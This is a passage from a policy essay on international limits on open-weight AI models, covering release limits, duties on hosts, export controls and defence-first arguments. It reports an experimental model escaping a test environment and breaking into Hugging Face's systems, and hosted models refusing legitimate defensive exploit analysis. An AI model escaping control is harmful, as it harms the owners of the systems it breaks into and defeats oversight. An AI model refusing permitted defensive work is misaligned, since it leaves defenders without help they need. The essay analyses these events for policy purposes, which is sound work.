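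Supporters of a release limit can reply that delay is worth having. The time gained is roughly the gap between the members' best model and the best model that a non-member is able and willing to publish. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so the United States would gain roughly that much time by withholding a model on its own. If China also joined, the gap to the next developer might be a couple of years, as Scher and colleagues guessed. China's membership might therefore triple the delay. A third state would add to the delay only if it were the closest behind.

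Governments could use those years to repair software and tighten the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, but if they did nothing, the delay would only postpone the harm. Members would also keep training under a release limit, so they would probably hold stronger private models when a non-party published its own, and could use them for defence. Under a training cap, a non-party that built a better model would overtake every state that complied, which is why Finke recommends letting parties leave on only four months' notice.

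A state outside the agreement might become able to build these models sooner than these estimates suggest. A large data centre can take a year or less to build, and distillation would let the state train its own models on the outputs of members' closed models. Members would have to identify such a state and persuade it to join before it released any weights, and it could demand a lot in return.

### The charge that a small club decides for everyone

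A limit written in Washington and Beijing would affect people who had no say in it. Özcan and colleagues raise this objection to their own scheme, asking whether some models will eventually become too capable for any safe form of openness, leaving most of the world without them. They accept that this may be the safest course. Startups, teachers and governments in poorer countries use open weights because they can adapt them and keep using them without anyone's permission. Gomes argues that restriction on its own would make the Global South more dependent on the countries that build the models.

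There are also reasons to suspect the club's motives. Loke and Casper warn that the American and Chinese governments may be tempted to use safety standards as weapons against each other's industries. MacCarthy thinks protectionism could lead American officials to organise a worldwide boycott of Chinese models, as they did with Huawei's telecoms equipment. He wants one set of safety tests for all models, whatever their origin. Yet on the day he published that proposal, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) advised the two governments to leave open-source policy out of their talks, in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

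One answer is that having no limit also lets a few people decide for everyone. Today a single developer can publish a model that no government can recall, and people in every country bear the risk whether or not they use it. This is a strong reply on the question of who decides, but it does much less to answer people who would lose a useful tool. They could fairly say that two powerful governments have no more right to choose for them than one company does.

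Members could make up for withholding a model by giving outsiders supervised access to it. A hospital in Kenya could use the model through a service monitored for misuse, and a verified university could study it in a sandbox. Outsiders would get most of the benefit in ordinary use, but they could not run the model offline, alter it freely or keep it if relations worsened.

The most serious loss is other governments' trust in supervised access. According to MacCarthy, the United States already uses export controls to decide which American models the public may use and which are limited to approved users. Other governments have noticed that a model they rely on could disappear overnight without explanation. This makes Washington's promise of supervised access less credible, and Beijing would have trouble making a more convincing one.

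Members could make the promise firmer by binding themselves to give notice and publish their reasons before they withdraw a service. They could also let outsiders help set the thresholds. Özcan and colleagues suggest a scientific body like the one that advises the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Scientists from countries with no frontier developer could sit on it without their governments holding any weights. Members have a selfish reason to do this, because a government that expects to lose access has a motive to pay for its own model or to welcome a company that wants to publish one.

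## The case for rules on everyone who hosts or runs released models

A cap on training or a limit on release can no longer contain a dangerous model once strangers hold its weights. But someone still has to store the weights, supply the chips that run them and decide what to ask the model to do. An agreement could put duties on all of these people.

The International Center for Law & Economics, an American research group, argues that the debate over chips understates the importance of the places where AI systems "actually meet the world", such as cloud services and monitoring tools. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), a post on the centre's blog, Truth on the Market, describes the firms that provide access to models as "often best positioned" to deal with misuse. The post also calls for governments to preserve a healthy mix of open and closed models. Rules on access suit people who dislike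 limits on release, because developers could still publish their models.

The leading open models are too large for an ordinary computer, so many people use them through a host, a company that runs the model for customers or rents them the chips to run it. A host can identify its customers, keep records and close accounts, much as the developer of a closed model can. It may also be able to restore some safeguards. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, notes that protection against AI-assisted cyber attacks depends largely on safeguards trained into the model and on classifiers, smaller models that screen requests. Anyone with the weights can discard the classifiers and find a way around the trained safeguards. But when a host runs the model, its customers have no access to the weights, so a law could require the host to use a classifier that customers could not remove.

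### Which states would have to adopt each duty

A takedown duty would require repositories, the sites that store models for download, to remove a prohibited model when an authority told them to. Stopping people from uploading it again is harder. A repository can recognise an exact copy by its hash, a short code computed from the file, but changing a single weight changes the hash. So the repository would also need a way to recognise modified copies, and many legitimate models are modified copies of other models.

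Cloud companies and data-centre owners would have to check who was renting their chips, who owned that customer and perhaps what the chips were for. Hosts that run models themselves might also have to screen requests. At a minimum, all 30 countries with GPUs in public clouds would have to impose these duties.

A reporting duty would require hosts to tell a national authority about serious incidents, such as a customer trying to plan an attack with a released model. A state would learn something from these reports even if it acted alone. An agreement could also have governments share the reports, to keep a customer expelled by one host from opening an account in another country.

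Criminal law would apply to the users themselves. Most states already punish hacking, whatever tools the hacker used, and United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every member state to prohibit private groups from making nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. An agreement might add offences, such as offering a prohibited model to others, and have states promise to extradite or prosecute offenders. But the threat of prison does little to deter people who don't expect to be caught, and prosecution usually comes after the harm.

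| Duty | Who must comply | States that would have to adopt it | Effect of a state staying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takedown | Repositories | Those with large repositories, then any that might shelter a copy | Anyone who looks for the model can still find it |
| Customer checks and screening | Cloud companies, data-centre owners and firms that run models for others | At least the 30 or so with GPU clouds | Refused customers can rent there |
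| Incident reports | Hosts and repositories | Useful from the first state onwards | Authorities learn less |
| Criminal law on misuse | Users | Nearly every state | Offenders can work from there |

The right-hand column differs from a release limit, where one publisher can undo everyone else's restraint. In an invented example, 1,000 people try to use a released model for crime, 800 of them through hosts in states that have adopted customer checks and screening. Those hosts catch half, or 400 people. If half of those caught then find another host or run the model themselves, the duties stop 200 people. If the states with the other hosts join too, the hosts catch 500. With fewer places left to go, perhaps only a quarter of those find another way, and the duties stop 375. The example illustrates how each new member could help without every state having to join.

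That advantage matters most for common crimes such as fraud and ordinary hacking. A group trying to make a pathogen needs to succeed only once, and it will keep looking until it finds a host that doesn't vet its customers. The duties therefore protect against such a group only as well as the most careless state enforces them.

### The switch that publication removes

In June 2026 the American government used a form of control that works only while a company has not released a model's weights. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department sent the company a private letter, apparently because it was worried about a jailbreak (a way round the model's safeguards), according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, says that the letter required a licence before any foreign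 person, inside or outside the United States, could have access to Fable 5 or Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide.

A second letter on 26 June exempted "certain trusted partners", according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Fable returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, while Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions. The government had imposed the original restrictions through one letter to one company, and it never published any of this in the Federal Register, its official gazette.

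The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in the middle of the same month, with open weights and a licence that allows almost any use. American government evaluators called it "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at the time. If the Commerce Department had wanted to withdraw GLM-5.2, it could have written to American repositories and cloud companies, but this would not have affected copies that people had already downloaded. The same would be true if an American company had published the weights. Anthropic could stop the use of its models only by refusing to run them, which would not stop people who had their own copies.

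The episode also suggests how hosts might behave under strict rules. Anthropic couldn't separate the foreign users from the Americans, so it cut off both. A cloud company under a similar order would have the same problem unless it had already checked its customers' identities, and a small host might find it cheaper to stop offering the model.

Each use of the switch also gives customers a reason to move to models that don't have one. President Macron of France warned at that month's G7 summit that a country able to "turn off the switch" overnight would hurt its own AI companies and the economies that relied on them. Kahn reports that more American businesses began to talk about open models after the controls, and that the most capable open models are Chinese.

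Khawam concludes that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints, meaning places where a government can stop something because everyone has to pass through them. Downloads are a poor chokepoint because no single government controls every site that could offer the file. Large collections of advanced chips are more promising because few firms make the chips, and anyone who wants to train a new model or serve a released one to millions of people needs a lot of them.

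### What a ban on open-weight models would involve

The action the Trump administration was considering against Chinese open models could have gone further. *Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, with Jennifer Tridgell and Chinmayi Sharma, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it relies on.

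A ban on publishing a model would bind a few developers, but a ban on using it would bind everyone who had a copy, and the ban would have to define which versions it covered. The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, asks how a ban on Chinese models would apply to an American company running one on its own servers, to a version that an American startup had improved, or to a later version hosted in Europe. Derivatives are common, and National Law Review reports that Alibaba's Qwen models are the base of roughly 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face. If the ban covered derivatives, it would outlaw a large share of the work that programmers have published. If it didn't, users could evade it with a little fine-tuning.

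A ban on hosting would be easier to enforce, because hosts are businesses with addresses and bank accounts. It might also hurt Chinese developers commercially. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that China gives the weights away, sells the products and services around them, and profits from the resulting dependency. Governments can regulate the customers, contracts and data centres those services need. But a ban on hosting would have little effect on a company that ran the model on its own servers, or on a criminal with enough chips.

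The free-speech argument that NTIA recorded is an obstacle here too. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, calls the question unsettled but says any licensing system for weights should include speech protections anyway. This matters for a takedown duty because, if a file is speech, an official who orders a repository to remove it is doing something close to censorship.

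Critics of broad controls also doubt that they would work. An article in Just Security, an American law and policy site, argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check who their users were, defeating the purpose of open access while doing little about misuse at home. An article in Tech Policy Press warns that wide restrictions may drive activity abroad and leave governments knowing less about where models go. Both articles are about export controls on models. Checks by cloud companies would avoid much of the objection about open access, since people could still download the weights freely and run them on their own machines. The objection about driving activity abroad would still apply, because an attacker who moves from a German cloud to an unregulated one becomes harder to watch.

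Another article in Tech Policy Press rejects a ban but proposes that developers of open models reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. The developer knows the model best and can test it before release, but hosts can act on what customers do with it months after the developer has lost any influence. Duties on developers and hosts cover different periods, so there is little reason to choose between them.

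### The American rule on rented chips

On 19 November 2026, a US rule took effect that put a duty of this kind on data centres worldwide. US export controls already kept the most advanced AI chips from Chinese companies, but those companies could rent time on the same chips elsewhere. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips while data centres there sold computing power to customers in China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, published the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), to stop this.

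The rule uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. An Nvidia H100 performs about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. Anyone who exports or passes on advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that gives a restricted company access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which takes the figure from TechCrunch.

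A restricted company is one with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in any of 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore is therefore restricted. The rule also covers indirect access. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that it extends beyond the direct customer to firms that train or provide models for restricted companies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) concludes that data centres may have to learn about their customers' customers. Access can be exempt from the licence requirement only if a company uses it exclusively for commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop.

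The rule applies worldwide because the United States claims authority over the chips wherever they are, including many chips made abroad with American technology. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier should obtain records of a foreign data centre's customer checks before selling to it, including checks on whether restricted companies own or control any of its customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the supplier must resolve the problem before selling. A data centre that later starts giving a restricted company access above the threshold needs its own licence, even if it bought the chips years ago. Those already giving such access have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

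Developers could do a good deal of training without crossing the threshold. Running at half their peak speed, as the MIRI draft assumes, 750 H100s would reach the draft's training cap in about 15 days and could match the training compute of DeepSeek-R1 in about two months. BIS counts capacity at one site or across linked sites, so a company that rented 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators might stay within the limit, though it would have to train on scattered clusters. Someone who only wants to run a released model needs far fewer chips.

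The BIS rule also depends on the customer's nationality. A Belgian extortion gang could rent 5,000 chips without a licence, while a Chinese hospital group that wanted 1,000 would need one. BIS wants to keep computing power from rival states, and mentions weapons and cyber-espionage among its reasons. A rule against misuse would have to cover what customers do with a model as well as who owns those customers. But the checks would be similar, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that suppliers must already ask whether a foreign data centre's customers are restricted companies.

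The United States did not need other governments' consent to write the rule, and it can enforce much of it by refusing to license chips. It does need their help to find out what happens inside their data centres, which is why BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. Those countries could face penalties such as import restrictions and tighter limits on chip sales. BIS also now requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that file reports. One state can therefore impose a duty on hosts abroad as long as they need something it controls, but American pressure would be much weaker against a data centre that uses Chinese chips.

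The legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules, and that it had backed a bill to give it power over such sales. BIS now says the sales were already unlawful from 2023, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) treats that claim as open to challenge. If an American court ruled against BIS, the duty on foreign hosts could disappear even if no foreign government had changed its position, whereas a duty that other states had written into their own law would survive.

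### Private use

Rules on hosts do nothing about people who run a model on their own machines. Most individuals can't afford enough chips to run one of the best open models, but a criminal business or a wealthy sect can. The rules should therefore work better against attackers with little money, who also gain most from a model someone else has trained.

Governments could try to control private use by registering chips or searching premises, but this would intrude on a great many innocent people. It could also hinder defence. The Atlantic Council describes how an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with hosted models, but they blocked the work, so it ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines. A duty on hosts to refuse more requests would produce more cases like this,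 unless legitimate defenders could get approval quickly. Otherwise, defenders who can afford chips would buy their own, as would attackers.

### National sovereignty and weak enforcement

Governments may accept the aim of these duties but object to Washington imposing them. Under the November rule, a Brazilian data centre might have to ask American officials for permission to serve a Chinese customer in Brazil, even though Brazilian law allows the transaction. Brazil has no vote on the threshold or the licence. A treaty could replace American licences with national ones under a common standard, but each government would then interpret that standard itself, and those that earn a lot from data centres would have reason to interpret it loosely.

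Malaysia is already moving towards its own rules for data centres. Its trade minister said in November that they would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Foreign suppliers cannot easily collect this information, which would help reveal data centres that have more chips than they admit. Malaysia may have acted partly to avoid worse treatment from the United States, but a requirement adopted under pressure can still be useful.

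Other states might sign but lack the staff to check anything. Suppliers can partly make up for this, because a chip seller in California can refuse to ship to a data centre whose records look wrong, even if the local government employs no inspectors. This works best at the time of sale, because afterwards the seller depends on the data centre to report changes in its customers, and the data centre may not report them if it would lose income.

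The rules against money laundering are a useful precedent. The Financial Action Task Force, a group of about 40 members, writes standards on how banks should check their customers and publicly lists countries that fall short. More than 200 jurisdictions have committed to the standards, because being listed makes it harder for a country's banks to do business abroad. Enforcement is still uneven, and much laundered money gets through. A similar system for cloud companies could make large-scale misuse more expensive, and a few rich states could start it.

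This kind of pressure would do much less to get released models taken down. Data centres need a steady supply of expensive chips from a handful of companies, so outsiders can threaten to cut them off. A site that offers a one-terabyte file needs only a cheap server and an internet connection, and nobody can cut off a whole country's supply of those over one model.

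## The case that limits on release cannot hold and defence should come first

If some company will sooner or later publish a dangerous model, and nobody can then take it down everywhere, governments may gain more by preparing for the capability than by trying to contain it. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that controls on development and release become less feasible as developers multiply, and that they block useful applications along with harmful ones. As a complement to controls, they call for more societal adaptation, which means reducing the harm expected from a capability that has already spread to a given extent. Others go further and say that limits on release delay access by a few months at most, and mostly for defenders. It is much easier to show that capability spreads than that limits hurt defenders more than attackers.

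### Using the lag to prepare

In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner separates policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability. A government can track who is building the most advanced systems by watching the largest training clusters, which keep getting more expensive. Stopping novices from getting AI help with engineering smallpox is harder, because any given capability keeps getting cheaper to reproduce. As an analogy, Toner imagines a nuclear bomb that needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

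Toner's alternative is to use what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between when people can see a capability coming and when it is widely available. During the buffer, governments know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. They could help power companies rework their security, and pay for defensive software built on the best models before attackers have equally good models. They could also screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and expand disease monitoring to defend against biological attacks. Toner says she is not an expert in either field and offers these ideas as sketches.

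She favours better testing and forecasting, which would start the buffer earlier, and withholding a model for a while, which would make it end later. She objects only to trying indefinitely to stop a capability from spreading, which she thinks would require ever more invasive controls and still fail.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan expect less from delay, putting the gap between frontier and publicly available capability at a few months at most in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* OODA Loop's *Why Blocking AI Models Won't Stop the Cyber Threats They Create* describes the June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models as a temporary solution, because other companies soon catch up. Kapoor and Narayanan add that if a cheaper training method defeated containment, the damage would be greater where governments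 had relied on containment and neglected other measures.

Kapoor and Narayanan take their main precedent from software security. For years anyone has been able to download fuzzers. These programs feed other software odd inputs until something breaks, and they find flaws on a scale no human can match. Defenders gained more from fuzzers than attackers did, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they test. They admit that earlier transitions went badly for a time. When computer worms were new, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

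### Whether limits mostly delay defenders

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a July letter from companies opposed to restrictions, argues that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and simulate attacks. It also says that more teams will find and repair flaws if more of them have the models. It concedes that a developer loses control of weights on release and that modified versions are hard to trace. According to AI Central's *Cui Bono*, the list of signatories grew from 25 companies to more than 270 within two weeks. Many of them sell the chips, cloud services or software that customers need to run open models. Their interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but the letter gives no evidence that defenders would gain more than attackers.

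Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) uses the Hugging Face break-in to argue that a closed model's safeguards can themselves be a security problem. Claude Opus and Fable refused much of the analysis of the break-in because their safeguards treated taking an exploit apart the same as launching one. Commey reports that the analysis covered more than 17,000 recorded events, and that finishing it in-house on the open-weight GLM-5.2 also kept the evidence from any outside provider.

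The case shows that refusals can hold up defenders in an emergency, but it doesn't show that defenders need public weights. Hugging Face recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted model ready on one's own machines. Commey suggests that a provider could also approve identified responders for emergency use, or that an operator could hold a private copy of a model. Any of these would have helped Hugging Face, but they would do less for a volunteer who maintains widely used software and has no relationship with any AI company. Not every defender could run a public model either. The developer of Kimi K3 recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it, so a small hospital would have to rent it from a host.

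Gomes expects that if governments restrict access and offer no supervised alternative, people will turn to unapproved tools, foreign clouds and providers outside Western regulation, where the authorities see less. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools.

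People evaded rules in both examples, but neither involved a developer withholding weights. The smugglers evaded export controls on hardware, and the employees used services that were open to the public. Someone who can't get an unpublished model can switch to a comparable one only if another developer offers it. Gomes accepts that limits can reduce real risks where a capability is extreme, and he thinks subsidised, monitored cloud access would keep more people where the authorities can see them.

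He also compares weights to strong encryption. The American government tried to restrict its export in the 1990s and failed because code is easy to copy. The comparison is good for weights that are already public but weaker for those that are not, because a competent programmer could write encryption software from a published description, whereas reproducing a frontier model takes an enormous training run.

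### Commey's model of withholding

Commey uses a welfare model to work out when withholding an AI model would favour attackers. Commey assumes that a developer already has a model useful for both attack and defence, and divides its potential users into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can find a substitute through theft, distillation, intermediaries or a foreign release. Opportunists have few such routes, and their numbers grow as public access gets easier. Defenders are the many scattered people and organisations that maintain and protect software.

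If the developer withholds the model, each group obtains an adequate substitute at a constant yearly rate λ, as with the channels of escape described earlier. Commey sets λ at 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so they wait 1.05 and 1.43 years on average. The chance that a group has a substitute after t years is 1 − e^(−λt). Release would give everyone the model at once, so it would raise each group's chance of having the model or a substitute by e^(−λt).

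| Group | Rate per year | Chance of holding a substitute after one year | Chance added by release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 61% | 39 points |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunists with no other route | 0 | 0% | 100 points |

Release therefore adds more for defenders than for sophisticated adversaries, and most of all for opportunists. The comparison between defenders and sophisticated adversaries also depends on how useful the model is to each. In Commey's baseline, it is slightly more useful for attack (1.10) than for defence (0.95). Multiplied by those figures, the gain after a year is 0.47 for defenders and 0.43 for adversaries, but adversaries gain more over any period shorter than about seven months.

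Commey also calculates how long each group would have the capability under withholding, counting later years for less. An actor who gets a substitute at time T and keeps it has e^(−ρT)/ρ discounted years of access, where ρ is the discount rate. Averaging over T gives λ/(ρ(λ + ρ)), where λ is the rate at which the group obtains substitutes. This average rises with λ, so withholding gives adversaries more access than defenders exactly when adversaries obtain substitutes at a higher rate (λ_S > λ_D). At Commey's discount rate of 0.35, adversaries get 2.09 discounted years and defenders 1.90. This advantage of about two months is a weak basis for a case against all limits.

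That condition does not decide whether to release. Commey scores each policy by its total welfare:

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I

Here b is the benefit people get from access, H is the harm, and I is a one-time penalty for irreversible losses. Part of the harm comes from the gap between adversaries' and defenders' capabilities, and this part grows faster than the gap. The rest comes from opportunists. Defenders do better when more of them take part, and Commey assumes that open release reaches more than five times as many defenders as controlled access. He also assumes that default safeguards, which experts can remove, deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and make defenders 13% less effective.

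He then compares four policies at these baseline values, and again at 2,048 other combinations of 13 inputs.

| Policy | What the developer does | Welfare at baseline | Share of combinations where it is best | Where it tends to win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | Keeps the weights and decides who may use the model | −1.459 | 18.3% | Severe misuse by opportunists, adversaries slow to find substitutes |
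| Defender-first window | Gives selected defenders the model early, then publishes it with safeguards | −1.067 | 31.3% | High misuse, but wide defensive access is valuable |
| Safeguarded open weights | Publishes at once with default safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% | Moderate misuse, defenders gain a lot from wide participation |
| Minimally restricted open weights | Publishes at once with few safeguards | −1.955 | 6.8% | Very little misuse to deter |

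In the baseline case of Commey's model, the best policy is to withhold the AI model from the public for 1.72 years while selected defenders use it, and then to publish it. Commey warns against treating that length as a recommendation, since he allowed no window longer than two years. Still, the result is a problem for anyone who cites his model against limits on release, because a long delay does slightly better than immediate release with safeguards even though adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do.

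A window helps only if defenders put the model to work before adversaries find a substitute and before publication. If defenders deploy at a rate of μ a year, the chance of that in a window of τ years is:

μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

Faster deployment by defenders would help much more than a longer delay. Commey's baseline assumes that defenders take about five months on average to deploy (μ = 2.5). A six-month window succeeds 60% of the time and a one-year window 70%, and no window, however long, succeeds more than 72% of the time. If defenders took two years on average, the one-year window would succeed only 26% of the time.

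All these rates are assumptions. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long attackers and defenders take to find substitutes and how many attackers public release would newly enable. The shares in the table depend on the ranges he chose, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. Controlled access is best in 8% of combinations when he narrows the ranges and in 32% when he widens them.

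Commey's model assumes that controlled access keeps opportunistic misuse at 4% of its open-release level forever. That is plausible only if no other developer publishes a comparable AI model, because opportunists could download that one instead. If foreign companies will publish regardless, Commey's model overstates the benefit of withholding. An agreement that bound those companies would make the 4% more realistic. The number of states that join therefore affects whether withholding is worthwhile, although it isn't an input to Commey's model.

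### What states would agree to

If defence comes first, states would use an agreement mainly to share defences. A state that secures its hospitals' networks benefits whether or not its neighbours do the same, and a state that stays out mostly harms itself. Toner thinks that managing misuse does not depend on one great international effort, because local governments and companies can do much of the work. Two states could start the agreement, and others could join when they saw an advantage.

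Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, gives governments a selfish reason to take part. He thinks damaging AI incidents may become persistent, so a country's gains from AI will depend on what remains after losses from accidents and misuse.

Gold Eagle, a US institution that the White House announced in July 2026, could be the start of such an agreement. It collects and checks reports of software flaws found with AI and passes them to the people who defend government systems and critical infrastructure. Other governments could contribute and receive reports. Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures on repairs made or harm avoided. Sharing between rivals would also be delicate, since a report of an unrepaired flaw is as useful to an attacker as to a defender. Even so, American and Chinese participants in a long-running dialogue have discussed whether the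 two countries could coordinate against misuse by non-state actors, and Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collects their essays.

The claim that defence can succeed without wide participation is fairly strong for cyber attacks and rather weak for biological ones. A repair to a common piece of software protects everyone who installs it, whichever country wrote it. Screening of DNA orders works more like a limit on release, because a buyer refused by one supplier can look for another that does not check. Disease monitoring has a similar weakness, since an outbreak can start in the country that monitors least.

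Defence also needs many more people to act within each country. Kapoor and Narayanan say that legislators would have to provide money, agencies would have to work together, and someone would have to pass warnings to schools, hospitals and small businesses. They doubt that the American government is good at this, and think this is partly why controls on a few AI companies look so tempting. Putting defence first would therefore require less diplomacy but much more ordinary administration, and governments have so far done little of this work.

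### Harms that are hard to defend against

Amodei rejects the claim that wide access favours defenders. According to *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* in The Indian Express, he fears that capable models could help people quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. If he is right, a buffer of a few months is far too short to build defences.

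One reply, from Kapoor and Narayanan, is that a biological attacker who has the information still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can tighten controls on these now without restricting any model. Another reply is that the buffer starts before a dangerous model exists. Toner judged in 2025 that it had already begun for known pathogens, after OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help. Governments have therefore had longer to prepare than the time it takes open models to catch up with closed ones.

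These replies are persuasive about what governments could do, but less reassuring about what governments have done. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves call the record on resilience underwhelming. The buffer doesn't bring a vaccine closer if nobody has funded the programme to develop it.

Defences against biological attacks also have to stop nearly every attempt, because a single success could do enormous harm. Stopping 95% would be an excellent result against fraud or ordinary hacking. But suppose, for illustration, that defences stop 95% of biological attempts and 20 groups try. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If a limit on release kept half of those groups from trying, the chance would fall to 40%. Limits reduce the number of attempts and defences reduce the share that succeed, so there is a good case for using both against a harm this large.

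Toner concedes two further limits to her argument. She is pessimistic about society's chances of coping if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years. She also does not apply the argument to loss of control, because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. The defence-first view therefore does little to address the reason for the MIRI draft.

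### Releases that cannot be undone

A developer can reverse a decision to withhold a model but not a decision to publish it. This is a reason to wait when nobody is sure how dangerous the model is, even if release looks slightly better on average.

Commey represents this as the one-time cost I, which he sets at 0.38 for safeguarded release and zero for controlled access. If the cost were about 0.73, controlled access would beat immediate release at his baseline. The defender-first window would still beat both until the cost reached roughly three times his figure, partly because the window postpones the loss and the model discounts it. At his discount rate of 0.35, harm five years away counts for only 17% as much as harm today, which is an odd way to value something permanent. Commey does not vary the rate. A lower one would give more weight to lasting benefits as well as lasting harm, so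 it might help either side.

People who put defence first can answer that withholding can also do permanent harm, because thieves might break into a provider on which everyone depends, or a government might capture it. Commey sets this harm at zero in his baseline but varies it elsewhere. Controlled access comes out best in 25.8% of combinations at the bottom of the range and 12.7% at the top. Those who favour defence can also say that one more release changes little if an equivalent model is already public. That is true of capabilities that others have published, but it gives no reason to publish a capability that only one laboratory has.

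A model can also become more dangerous than its developer measured before release. Toner worries that someone may find a technique that suddenly makes already released models much better at hacking. No provider could switch off the models whose weights are public, so defenders would have to fix vulnerable systems before attackers reached them.

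## How far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, and who releases them

The lag is the time between the best closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model reaching it. Both the time defenders have to prepare and the time a release limit can gain depend on this lag. Estimates for one model, GLM-5.2, range from about three and a half months to almost seven. Evaluators tested different skills and did not all measure the lag from the same starting point.

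### How to measure a lag

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In October 2025 it used the ECI to measure how long open models had taken to match closed ones since January 2023. The average lag was 3.5 months (rounded to three in its headline), with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3. The lag varied a lot. Open models took about 14 months to match GPT-4, with DeepSeek-V2, whereas Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model from its release in July 2024 until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

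For January to May 2026, Epoch AI used a different method and estimated a lag of four months. For each day, it compared the best available open model with the leading closed models and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The open model counted as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples representing the uncertainty in the scores. Under a stricter test, which required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Google released the closed Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. That two-point difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either score, so the choice of test matters a good deal.

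Since four months also lies inside the interval around the earlier estimate, the two figures are weak evidence that the gap has widened.

The measured lag also depends on the date from which it is counted. Suppose a company releases a closed model in January and a clearly better one in March, and an open model matches the first in June. The 2026 method gives a lag of three months, because it counts from the release of the better closed model in March. Most other evaluators would count from the January release and get five months.

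Nearly all published figures measure how long ago the best closed models were as capable as the best open ones are now. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, contrasts this backward-looking gap with a forward-looking one, the time until the trailing side reaches today's frontier. Defenders need the forward-looking figure, but it is a forecast that depends on assumptions about compute, talent and how much AI speeds up its own development.

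Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. Closed developers also keep some of their most capable models unreleased, which the index cannot include. These unreleased models matter to an agreement because a laboratory could publish or lose their weights as soon as training ends, months before any outsider tests them.

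### Government tests of Chinese models

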